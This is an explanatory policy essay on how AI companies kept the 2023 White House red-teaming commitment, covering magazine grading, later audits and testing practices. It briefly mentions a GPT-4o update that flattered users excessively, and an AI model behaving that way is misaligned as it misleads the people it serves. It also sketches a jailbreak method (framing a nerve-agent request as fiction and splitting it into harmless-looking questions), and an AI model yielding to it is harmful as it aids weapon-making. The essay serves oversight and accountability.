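# MIT Technology Review's 2024 check on the White House red-teaming commitment

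## What the companies promised in July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House about the safety and security of their AI technology. A year later, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven companies what they had done, had outside researchers review the answers, and graded each commitment. She gave Commitment 1, to have insiders and outside experts test AI systems for dangers, a "Good", with caveats.

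The weight that grade deserves depends on exactly what the companies promised. The White House published long and short versions of the promise, which differ in ways that matter for grading it.

### Testing, outside testing and checking the tests

In red-teaming, a tester plays the adversary and probes an AI model for flaws, dangerous abilities and ways to misuse it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) explains that, for chatbots and other generative systems, the term increasingly also covers provoking a model into wrong or undesired answers.

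Suppose a tester asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot refuses. The tester asks again, presenting the request as a scene in a thriller, and then splits it into a dozen chemistry questions that each seem harmless. If the combined answers would help someone make the nerve agent, the tester has found a flaw. The developers retrain the model or add a filter, and the tester tests it again.

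Red-teaming is internal when a company's own staff do it. They know the system and can work on versions that nobody else sees, but their employer also wants to ship the product. External red-teaming brings in people from outside the company, such as a virologist or a security firm. These people are not necessarily independent, because the company may still choose them, pay them and bind them to secrecy. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers typically give outsiders access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. The glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, also describes structured testing "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers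 of AI".

Independent verification means that someone the company does not control checks that the testing took place and found what the company says. Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures the properties of a system, from verification, which confirms whether a claim is true. If the virologist spends two weeks with a model and the company then announces that outside experts found no serious biological risk, she has evaluated the model, but the announcement is still unverified. To verify it, another person has to look at her notes, establish which version of the model she had, and compare her findings with the published summary.

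Commitment 1 covers internal and external red-teaming. It contains no promise of independent verification.

### The long version and the short one

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Under Commitment 1 the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", and then, in the explanatory paragraph below, something more demanding. They would build a detailed and specialized red-teaming regime, bring independent domain experts into it, and apply it to every major public release of a new model within scope. The companies would give "significant attention" to five areas of risk:

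- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to designing, acquiring or using a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, though the White House allowed that these abilities can also serve defenders
- system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems
- self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to make copies of itself
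- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The companies also promised to continue researching how AI systems reach their decisions and how to harden them against misuse. At least one signatory, OpenAI, published the long version of the commitments in full on its website, in *Moving AI governance forward*.

The White House issued a fact sheet on the same day. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds a copy titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet condenses Commitment 1 to two sentences. The companies promise "internal and external security testing" of their AI systems before release, carried out "in part" by independent experts. Biosecurity, cybersecurity and broader societal effects are given as examples of the risks the testing guards against.

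The fact sheet is stricter than the long version in some respects. It requires testing before release, while the long version requires a testing regime for major public releases and addresses timing only in a general statement in the preamble. The fact sheet also refers to the companies' "AI systems" without limiting them to the most powerful ones. But it leaves out tool use and self-replication, and it doesn't require companies to publish how the red-teaming was done, though it has a separate item on public reporting. Its requirement that outsiders do the testing "in part" is also vague, and hiring one consultant for a week would arguably satisfy it.

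Heikkilä graded the companies against the fact-sheet wording, so a company could do well by showing that it had tested its systems before release with some outside help. It did not need to show that it had covered all five risk areas or told the public how it tested.

### Which models counted

The long version of the commitments opens by limiting their scope. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In Commitment 1, the companies promise a red-teaming regime for new models "within scope", so this limit determines which releases the regime has to cover.

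Within days, Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments did not apply to systems only as capable as GPT-4 or less capable, and seemingly not to narrow, specialized systems either. Fist still saw value in the commitments because the seven signatories included most of the organizations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. Getting voluntary promises from everyone able to build a narrow system, he thought, would have been close to impossible.

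Inflection, one of the first seven signatories, supplies a clean example of a release that the clause missed. On March 7, 2024, the company put a new model into its chatbot Pi, which by its own count had six million monthly users. According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), the model achieved a little over 94% of GPT-4's average performance across a range of tasks, with 40% of the computation used to train GPT-4. Now apply the clause:

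1. The White House named GPT-4 as part of the July 2023 frontier.
2. A model in scope must be more powerful overall than that frontier.
3. Inflection-2.5 came out below GPT-4 on its maker's own figures.

Inflection AI had signed the commitments, and its release of Inflection-2.5 was public and arguably major, but Commitment 1 still did not require red-teaming of the model. The company could have skipped testing it altogether without breaking the July text. It may still have tested it. A few months earlier, Inflection AI wrote in *Inflection-2* (2023) that its safety team rigorously evaluated its models and that the company had been the first to sign the White House commitments.

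The example is easy because 94% falls short on any reading. Closer cases would be harder, since the White House did not say how to measure "overall more powerful". It is also not quite clear whether "current" meant the frontier in July 2023 or the frontier when each new model was released. Under the first reading, the commitment would cover every serious new model within a couple of years. Under the second, it would cover only models that beat everything else on the market, so the company in second place could keep releasing models indefinitely without having to red-team them.

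In September 2023 the White House changed which models the commitment covers. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself has produced. This suits a company behind the leaders much better. In November 2023, for example, Inflection announced Inflection-2, which it called the second most capable language model in the world and "substantially more capable" than its own Inflection-1. The July clause would leave out such a model because it is behind the frontier, but the September clause would cover it.

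The September text is looser elsewhere. Signatories have to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new phrase makes their understanding of red-teaming subject to privacy law, regulation and contractual obligations. Some loosening was probably unavoidable once the signatories included companies whose main business is not building frontier models.

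Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on September 12, 2023, the day the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed on July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

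It is uncertain whether the first seven companies took on the September scope. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" when the eight joined, which might suggest that the scope changed for all the companies. But the White House's September announcement attributed the commitments to "these eight" companies and did not indicate that the earlier signatories had agreed to new terms. The safer reading is that the July clause still bound the seven companies that Heikkilä questioned.

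### What the companies had to publish

Commitment 1 ends by saying that the companies will tell the public about their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in their transparency reports. This clause only requires a company to disclose how it tests. The findings were to appear in the same reports under the separate sixth commitment, on public reporting. In the preamble, the White House went further than either commitment and listed making the results of safety assessments public among the companies' duties, with no exceptions.

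This clause is the easiest part of Commitment 1 for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether a procedure has been published. But it has the same gap as the rest, because the companies promised transparency reports only for significant new models within scope. A release like Inflection-2.5 was therefore exempt from both the reporting and the red-teaming.

### What was missing

The commitment sets no minimum number of testers or hours, and no standard for when an outside expert counts as independent. A note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, criticized it for giving no detail on what the testing will look like or who will do it. This vagueness partly reflected the state of the field. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of the practice, found no consensus on its scope, its structure or the criteria for assessing it, and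 warned that using red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater". The White House could hardly have pointed the companies to an agreed standard in July 2023, but it could have asked them to write down their own.

The text also does not specify what should happen after a test goes badly, so a company could hire excellent testers, ignore their findings, and still meet the literal terms of Commitment 1. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that nothing requires a company to brief its senior people on red-team results before they decide on a release. It is also unclear whether outside experts will test the version that the public will use or an earlier one that may change during further training.

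No one had the job of monitoring the companies. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote in the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but "don't detail who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable". CNAS's Fist wanted mechanisms for companies to prove they had done enough, because a company can do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce a risk. No such mechanism followed. Two years later, Wang and colleagues called the absence of any monitoring a key design flaw and found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had kept its word.

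The commitments also set no reporting date. The companies did not have to account for themselves after six months or a year, which is partly why a magazine ended up asking the questions. A dated report might also have shown whether the promise changed anything, which is now difficult to reconstruct. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), another law firm's note, observed that many AI companies already engaged in red-teaming when they signed. A signatory that can point to plenty of testing in 2024 may therefore have just carried on as before.

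The announcement contained no penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) identified one indirect route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair and deceptive business practices and has treated a company's failure to honor its public statements as such a practice. The threat was real but probably weak for Commitment 1, since the commission would have to show that a company had broken a promise whose terms nobody had defined.

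The White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding rules, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that would have made developers of the riskiest models share their red-team results with the government. President Trump later rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that the voluntary commitments were never undone.

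## The July 2024 check: questions, answers and grade

On July 22, a day after the first anniversary of the signing, Heikkilä (2024) graded the companies in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* Six of the first seven signatories had answered her questions. Inflection, whose chief executive Mustafa Suleyman had left for Microsoft that March, declined to comment. MIT Technology Review later updated the article with information from Meta.

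Two outside researchers, Merve Hickok and Rishi Bommasani, read the replies. Hickok lectures at the University of Michigan and works on AI, democracy and social justice. Bommasani, of Stanford University, later helped score the same companies in the paper by Wang and colleagues. Brandie Nonnecke, who directs the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, commented on the commitments more generally.

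Nobody tested a model for the article or inspected a company's test records. Wang and colleagues largely agreed with Heikkilä's findings but noted that she considered only the companies' "brief responses". Her method could establish what the companies were willing to claim and whether two informed readers found it adequate, but not whether a particular test had taken place or was any good. Some of the replies concern tests that the companies or the testers also described elsewhere, so those replies can be partly checked.

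### What the six companies replied

All six said that both insiders and outsiders red-team their models. The examples they gave were much more uneven.

| Company | Example | Outside organization named | Risks mentioned | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Work on child safety | Thorn | Child safety | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Tests of Claude 3.5 | UK AISI, METR, Thorn | Autonomy (METR), child safety (Thorn) | Yes, for UK AISI |
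| Google | Internal red-teaming of Gemini | None | Elections, societal risks, national security | Not stated |
| Meta | Risk evaluations of Llama 3 | Thorn | Weapons, cyberattacks, child exploitation | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Evaluation of its image tool | NewsGuard | Harmful images | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Preparedness team and outside experts | None | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion | Yes |

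The replies, as Heikkilä reported them, included no test results. OpenAI and Google named no outside organization. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cited Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, but a company can work with such a group without letting it red-team a model. Only Anthropic and Microsoft named an outside body that they said had examined a particular product.

Anthropic gave the most detailed answer. It said UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 before release, and METR, a nonprofit that develops ways to measure dangerous AI abilities, had made an "initial exploration" of how well the model could act on its own. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* confirms both, and adds that UK AISI tested a near-final version and passed its results to its American counterpart. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this "a rare move".

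But the addendum contains no findings from either outside tester. Anthropic reported that in its own tests for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks, the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, its previous best model, and stayed below the company's safety thresholds, but it did not publish the scores. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarizes what the American and British institutes found when they tested the next version, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024, three months after Heikkilä's article.

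It is also unclear how much UK AISI could do with the first version. A safety-trained model refuses dangerous requests, so a tester who asks for help with a pathogen may not find out what the model knows. In its own tests, Anthropic used "internal research techniques" to get answers without refusals. In a June 2024 forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman took the word "internal" as a sign that UK AISI had only shallow access. He warned that users, who have far more time, might later find abilities that a tester with such access had missed. His inference is reasonable, but he based it on what Anthropic did not say.

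Google's reply may have understated its testing, so a reply to a journalist that gives little detail is weak evidence that a company tested little. The reply described internal red-teaming, but Stein-Perlman recalled that Google DeepMind had also let outside testing groups turn down or switch off safety filters, which is arguably better access than UK AISI had to Claude. Hersey also understood that Google DeepMind had already given models to UK AISI.

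Microsoft's example is the easiest to follow up because the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (May 2024) gives numbers. NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sources, prompted the image generator Designer to illustrate false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Of the 275 images, 33 (12%) contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved its filters, reran the failed prompts itself, and reported problematic content in 3.6% of the images.

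Microsoft did not say what the 3.6% is a share of. If it is a share of the new images alone, and Designer made one for each earlier failure, about one bad image remained. If it is a share of all 275, about ten remained, or nearly a third of the original failures.

An outsider tested a Microsoft product and Microsoft published an unflattering number, but the exercise covered only one product and one kind of harm. Microsoft wrote in the same report that it was still "building external red teaming capacity" to test highly capable models for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks, the first two dangers listed in the White House fact sheet. This was ten months after Microsoft signed the commitment and two months before Heikkilä graded the company. For high-risk applications, Microsoft already used "experts independent from the product team", who could still be Microsoft employees.

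The other three replies contain fewer details that can be checked. OpenAI's preparedness team is internal, and the company did not name the outside experts who tested its models before launch. Meta listed serious risks for Llama 3 but did not say who had looked for them. This omission matters more for Meta than for the others because anyone can download Llama 3, and Meta cannot recall copies if someone later finds a flaw. Amazon's only specific example was Thorn, so it gave no specifics on biological or cyber risks.

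When the companies signed, Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, raised questions about outside testing in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*. He asked who the testers would be, whether the government would certify them, what criteria they would use to call a product safe, and how long they would need. A year later, the replies answered only the first question, and only for some of the companies.

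### A "Good" with two reservations

Heikkilä gave the companies one shared grade of "Good" on Commitment 1, so the grade does not distinguish Anthropic's reply from Amazon's, and it can hardly apply to Inflection.

Hickok wanted independent researchers to have broader access to the companies' models. Bommasani wanted evidence that the companies' measures reduce risk. For example, a reader can learn that a company works with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, without learning whether its model has become less useful to an abuser.

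Microsoft's work with NewsGuard comes closest to what Bommasani was asking for, because it includes failure rates from before and after the fix. But Microsoft measured the second rate itself, on prompts it had already seen. A filter tuned to those prompts would do well on the retest but might still miss new ones.

Heikkilä checked eight commitments and, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, found more evidence of action on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

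Her harshest conclusion, that the commitments had brought no meaningful transparency or accountability, applied to all eight together and was not her grade for red-teaming. Hickok's best-known line from the article was similarly broad. A University of Michigan notice, *Hickok* (Hindi, 2024), quotes her as saying that the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. In the same sentence, Hickok credited them with "some good practices towards their own products".

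The grade and the verdict are compatible, because six companies can all test their models while the public sees almost none of the results. The fact sheet called for testing by independent experts only "in part", so "Good" is a defensible grade for the group, though a little generous to Amazon and Microsoft. The grade does not mean that outsiders confirmed the tests.

### Who writes the exam

Nonnecke objected that the companies are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", a remark that her institute, CITRIS, repeats in *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation*. Days after the signing, Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) had already quoted her as saying that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". She still thought that, without comprehensive federal legislation, the United States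 should demand that the companies follow through, and should think carefully about how rigorously they were verifying themselves.

The exam comparison covers five tasks: writing the questions, choosing the examiner, deciding how much of the model the examiner may see, marking the answers and publishing the marks. The companies did not do all of these themselves. NewsGuard wrote the prompts for Designer, and UK AISI belongs to a government that Anthropic does not control. Nonnecke's objection is therefore too strong about who wrote the questions in the two best examples in the replies.

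It is much stronger on access and publication, as METR's experience shows. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an interview released six days after Heikkilä's article, METR's head said that it had done its evaluations for companies under non-disclosure agreements and could only ask afterwards for permission to publish related research. METR had no power to tell a company what to do.

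METR was blunter in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, writing that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations, and said that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and that there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform a release. These remarks predate any detailed published account of its work on Claude 3.5, where Anthropic may have given it better terms. Still, a reader who saw METR's name in Anthropic's reply could easily have assumed much more oversight than METR claimed.

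The companies may have influenced the commitments as well as the tests. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew that the commitments' vague wording could reflect what the companies had been willing to accept. Heikkilä's check partly avoided this influence, because Hickok and Bommasani did not work for any of the companies they assessed. But the companies still chose which tests to tell Heikkilä about.

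### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Bommasani told Heikkilä that it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken the same steps without them.

He was very probably right to doubt it for internal red-teaming. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and Seamans thought all seven companies "surely already do testing" and that the new element was the use of outsiders.

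Even external red-teaming was not new at OpenAI. The company gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to GPT-4 as part of its expert red-teaming. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before signing the White House commitments. The center's access had serious limits, since it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which had a longer memory for text and solved problems better.

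Microsoft, however, described its plans for outside testing of highly capable models as consistent with its White House commitments, which suggests that the pledge at least shaped them. Anthropic's safety policy required the full evaluation protocol after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that threshold, but Anthropic ran a range of safety tests anyway, and in the addendum it cited its White House commitment to test before any major release.

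The addendum does not quite support the claim that the White House commitment changed Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic's main reason was that it still had a lot to learn about evaluations and wanted the practice. It wrote that this view was "reflected in" its commitments, and it listed pledges made to the G7 and at the Seoul AI summit alongside the American one. The British government set up UK AISI, Anthropic's most impressive outside tester, in November 2023, after the White House commitment of that July.

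The commitments most likely did little for internal testing but encouraged outside testing at companies such as Microsoft, which had less of it. Wang and colleagues later recommended dated progress reports for such pledges. Without one, the "Good" grade reflects only how the companies said they were testing in July 2024, so it is poor evidence that voluntary commitments work.

Robyn Patterson, a White House spokesperson, gave Heikkilä a warmer assessment. She said the administration was grateful for the companies' progress on the commitments, which came on top of what President Biden's executive order required of them. The order complicates the question further because it gave developers of the riskiest models a legal reason to have red-team results ready, regardless of what they had promised the year before. Patterson added that the president was still calling on Congress to pass bipartisan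 AI legislation.

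## Other checks of the same promise, July 2024 to August 2025

The fact sheet that Heikkilä graded against omits self-replication, although the long version of Commitment 1 lists it. Around the same anniversary, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* covered that risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves.

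A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the company did not specifically test for self-replication, but said it did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could count as a precursor. Breaking into a server is only one of the skills a model would need to spread. It would also have to obtain its own files, find somewhere to run them and keep the copy going. Anyone can download Llama 3, so the files would be easy to get, and the other skills arguably matter more at Meta than at its rivals. Still, the White House commitment was only to give the risk "significant attention", and Meta could argue that testing for a precursor is enough.

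Stein-Perlman thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, objected that outsiders could not tell whether they were. Even when a company claimed comprehensive red-teaming, he said, outsiders did not know the results or "exactly what they are testing for".

### One week for GPT-4o

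Outsiders learned something about the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o because employees talked. On July 12, 2024, ten days before Heikkilä's article, the Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

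OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch was stressful. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He considered that sufficient but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities. OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming.

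Both sides agree that testing took a week but disagree on whether that was enough. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, so they objected more to the testing process than to the model itself.

The week also covered only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which names the outside testers, describes external red-teaming as a separate exercise in which more than 100 people from 29 countries tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Roughly ten weeks of this work came before the release on May 13, and about six weeks came after. Some of the later testing may have concerned features that OpenAI had held back, but any later testing of the version already in public use came too late to affect the launch.

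According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company released a later update to GPT-4o without testing specifically for excessive flattery and agreement, although some expert testers had felt that its behavior was "slightly off". None of this clearly breaks Commitment 1, which sets no minimum hours of testing and doesn't require a company to act on what testers notice.

The Post's report prompted questions from Congress. On July 22, the day of Heikkilä's article, senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to OpenAI about its safety commitments, according to Maui Now's *Schatz demands answers from OpenAI in controversial ChatGPT ‘spring update’* (2024). In the *Letter to OpenAI*, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, they asked whether the company let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it would give government agencies its next foundation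 model to test before deployment. OpenAI replied that it was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage", NDTV (2024) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added on social media that the company was working on an agreement to give US AISI early access to the model.

In a separate letter to OpenAI, Senator Chuck Grassley worried that its nondisclosure agreements might be stopping employees from reporting problems to regulators. His concern matters for grading the companies because neither OpenAI's reply to Heikkilä nor its list of outside testers would have shown how little time the preparedness team had.

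### The companies answer again

In November 2024, MLex, a news service that covers regulation, obtained updates from the first seven signatories. Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that all seven said they tested their latest systems internally and externally before release.

Inflection, which had declined to comment to Heikkilä, now sent a statement from its new chief executive, Sean White. He said the company was still working on safety checks before release, on red-teaming by both insiders and outsiders, and on studying the risks AI poses to society. White named no tester, model or result, and Inflection was the only one of the seven companies that gave no details of its steps.

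OpenAI's answer was better than in July, when it had named no outside organization. Like Anthropic, it now said that it tested its newest models with UK AISI and US AISI before launch. Miller noticed that none of the companies' updates contained the word "audit".

Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's special adviser on AI, gave the most favorable official verdict. At an event in Washington that September, he said that the companies "have lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system, showing the testing they had done. Buchanan was speaking for the administration that had obtained the promises, and he was praising the companies for publishing their tests, which they could do in full even if the tests were hurried.

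William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, was more concerned with the tests themselves. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told a Senate subcommittee on September 17 that OpenAI had pioneered aspects of testing for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He feared that the company would miss such abilities in future systems. He had resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o evaluations, so he could describe a pattern at the company but not corroborate the account of that week. He wanted the law to require third-party testing before and after release, with the results shared.

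David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, testified at the same hearing and attached Heikkilä's article to his statement. *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024) called the White House commitments "positive steps" but not enough. Miller reported that by then EPIC had also complained to the Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had failed to put effective testing in place against inaccuracy and bias.

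### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

All these checks relied on accounts from companies or their critics. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a more systematic check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by December 31, 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the Post's account of GPT-4o could not lower OpenAI's score.

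Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 items and at first agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four then settled the rest by discussion. Companies passed a little over half of the items on average, and two people assigning passes at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the initial agreement was respectable but not high. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

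Three of the indicators concern Commitment 1:

- **Internal red-teaming.** The company distinguishes its internal from its external work, and the internal work covers at least misuse, societal risks and national security.
- **External red-teaming.** The company describes a structured exercise by outside experts, including their role and activities. A bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, does not count.
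- **Coverage of risks.** The company's red-teaming covers every risk area in the long version of the commitment.

With three indicators, a company can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The first seven signatories did as follows.

| Company | Internal | External | Coverage | Score | Reason for each lost point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | None lost |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | None lost |
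| Google | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | Coverage: no testing of system interaction and tool use |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | Coverage: no evidence on self-replication or tool use |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% | External: no evidence found. Coverage: no evidence on self-replication or tool use |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | 33% | External: unclear whether outside experts had tested its models. Coverage: autonomy and self-replication missing |
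| Inflection | No | No | No | 0% | Internal: no evidence that tests covered the required areas. External: outside experts mentioned without details. Coverage: incomplete |

Six of the first seven signatories passed the criterion for internal red-teaming, four passed for external red-teaming and two for coverage. Together they earned 12 of 21 possible points, or 57%. The nine later signatories earned 5 of 27, which lowers the average for all 16 companies to 35%.

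The coverage column supports what Stein-Perlman found a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta lost the point at least partly over self-replication, as did Amazon. Meta had a gap in its testing, as its spokesperson had already admitted, but Microsoft and Amazon may have done the testing without publishing it.

Fergusson's complaint about missing results also holds up fairly well. Of the first seven signatories, Wang and colleagues credited only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI with publishing the results of adversarial testing such as red-teaming. That indicator falls under the separate commitment on public reporting. Amazon, Google and Meta had described such testing but not given the results. Buchanan's praise has more support on safety evaluations in general, for which five of the seven earned credit.

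### How firm the scores are

A zero in the study means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company did no testing. Wang and colleagues stress that, outside the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. For red-teaming, this is a little too generous to the companies, because the long version of Commitment 1 ends with a promise to disclose their red-teaming procedures. A company that tested a model covered by the commitment but said nothing about how it did so left part of Commitment 1 unfulfilled.

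Some individual scores are open to dispute. Amazon lost the external point because the researchers found "no relevant evidence", yet in another row of their table on Amazon they note that the company reports using external red-teaming. That mention may have been too thin to pass, since the indicator requires a description of what the outsiders did, but the stated reason is still wrong because there was some evidence.

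Microsoft's missing external point is also debatable. The transparency report that Wang and colleagues cite against the company also describes NewsGuard's tests of Designer. Those tests were hardly a full testing regime, but Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point solely for taking part in a public exercise, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. It is hard to see why NewsGuard's work should not count too.

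Anthropic may have received one point too many. The researchers said they credited it with full coverage because it red-teamed for national security, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for trust and safety. Elsewhere in Anthropic's table, they mention tests for autonomous replication and cyber risks, but they do not mention tool use when justifying the coverage point. Google lost its coverage point for that same omission. Anthropic may well have tested tool use, but the study does not show that it did, and the researchers seem to have held Google to a stricter standard.

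These disputes change the total for the first seven signatories only moderately. Without Anthropic's coverage point, the total would be 11 of 21, or 52%. If Anthropic kept that point and Amazon and Microsoft received their external points, the total would be 14 of 21, or 67%.

The choice of models is another problem. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship at the end of 2024, partly because the September 2023 text refers to a company's "most advanced model". But the July text, which probably still bound the first seven companies, covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. The researchers chose Phi-4, a small model, for Microsoft and Inflection 3.0 for Inflection. Neither was clearly beyond the frontier, so a company could lose points over a release that its promise did not cover. For Google they used Gemini 1.0, although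 newer Gemini models were available by then.

### Why "Good" and 35% can both be fair

Most of the apparent difference between Heikkilä's grade and the study's 35% average comes from which companies are included. The study's average covers nine companies that she did not assess. The average for the first seven signatories alone is 57%, and it rises to 67% (12 of 18) if Inflection, which gave her no answers, is also left out.

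The standards also differ. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all lost their coverage points over self-replication, tool use or both, and the fact sheet Heikkilä used mentions neither. Without the coverage indicator, the six companies that replied to her earned 10 of 12 points, or 83%.

The two points still missing are those for external testing at Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies told Heikkilä that outsiders tested their models, and her method allowed her to take that into account, but Wang and colleagues required a public description of the outsiders' work. The "Good" is therefore a fair judgment of whether six companies reported doing the two kinds of testing named in the fact sheet. The 35% fairly measures how much of the longer promise all 16 signatories could document publicly, and it is the better guide to what an outsider can confirm.

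Wang and colleagues call the 2024 article the most comprehensive analysis of the commitments apart from their own. They say their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's and differ mainly in being deeper and more specific. The agreement is weaker on red-teaming. In their study, the first seven signatories scored 57% on red-teaming but between 71% and 76% on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting, where Heikkilä had found less evidence of action than on red-teaming.

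This reversal probably has more to do with how hard the indicators were to meet than with how the companies behaved. Every company earned a point on information sharing by joining a US AISI consortium, but the coverage point for red-teaming required work on every listed risk. Comparing scores across commitments is therefore a poor way to judge which promise the companies took most seriously.

The two checks are not fully independent, so where they agree, they confirm each other less strongly than two separate results would. Bommasani reviewed the companies' replies for Heikkilä before he helped design and apply the scoring, and the paper includes thanks to her for discussions. The scoring still adds a good deal, because it includes a reason for every point and anyone can look up the documents behind it.

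## Outside testing and new promises, 2025 to December 2026

Since 2024, outsiders have gained better access to the companies' models, mostly through government testing bodies, and some have published their findings. This partly meets the requests of Hickok, who wanted broader access, and Bommasani, who wanted evidence that the companies' measures reduce risk. But the companies still have a large say in what the public learns, and the agreement six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 promises less disclosure than the 2023 agreement.

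### The old promise under a new president

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the companies did not withdraw their 2023 commitments. Anthropic caused some doubt in March 2025 by removing the commitments from its website, then told TechCrunch that it remained committed to them. The removal broke no promise, but because nobody monitors the commitments, a company's website is often the only place outsiders can look up what it has done about them.

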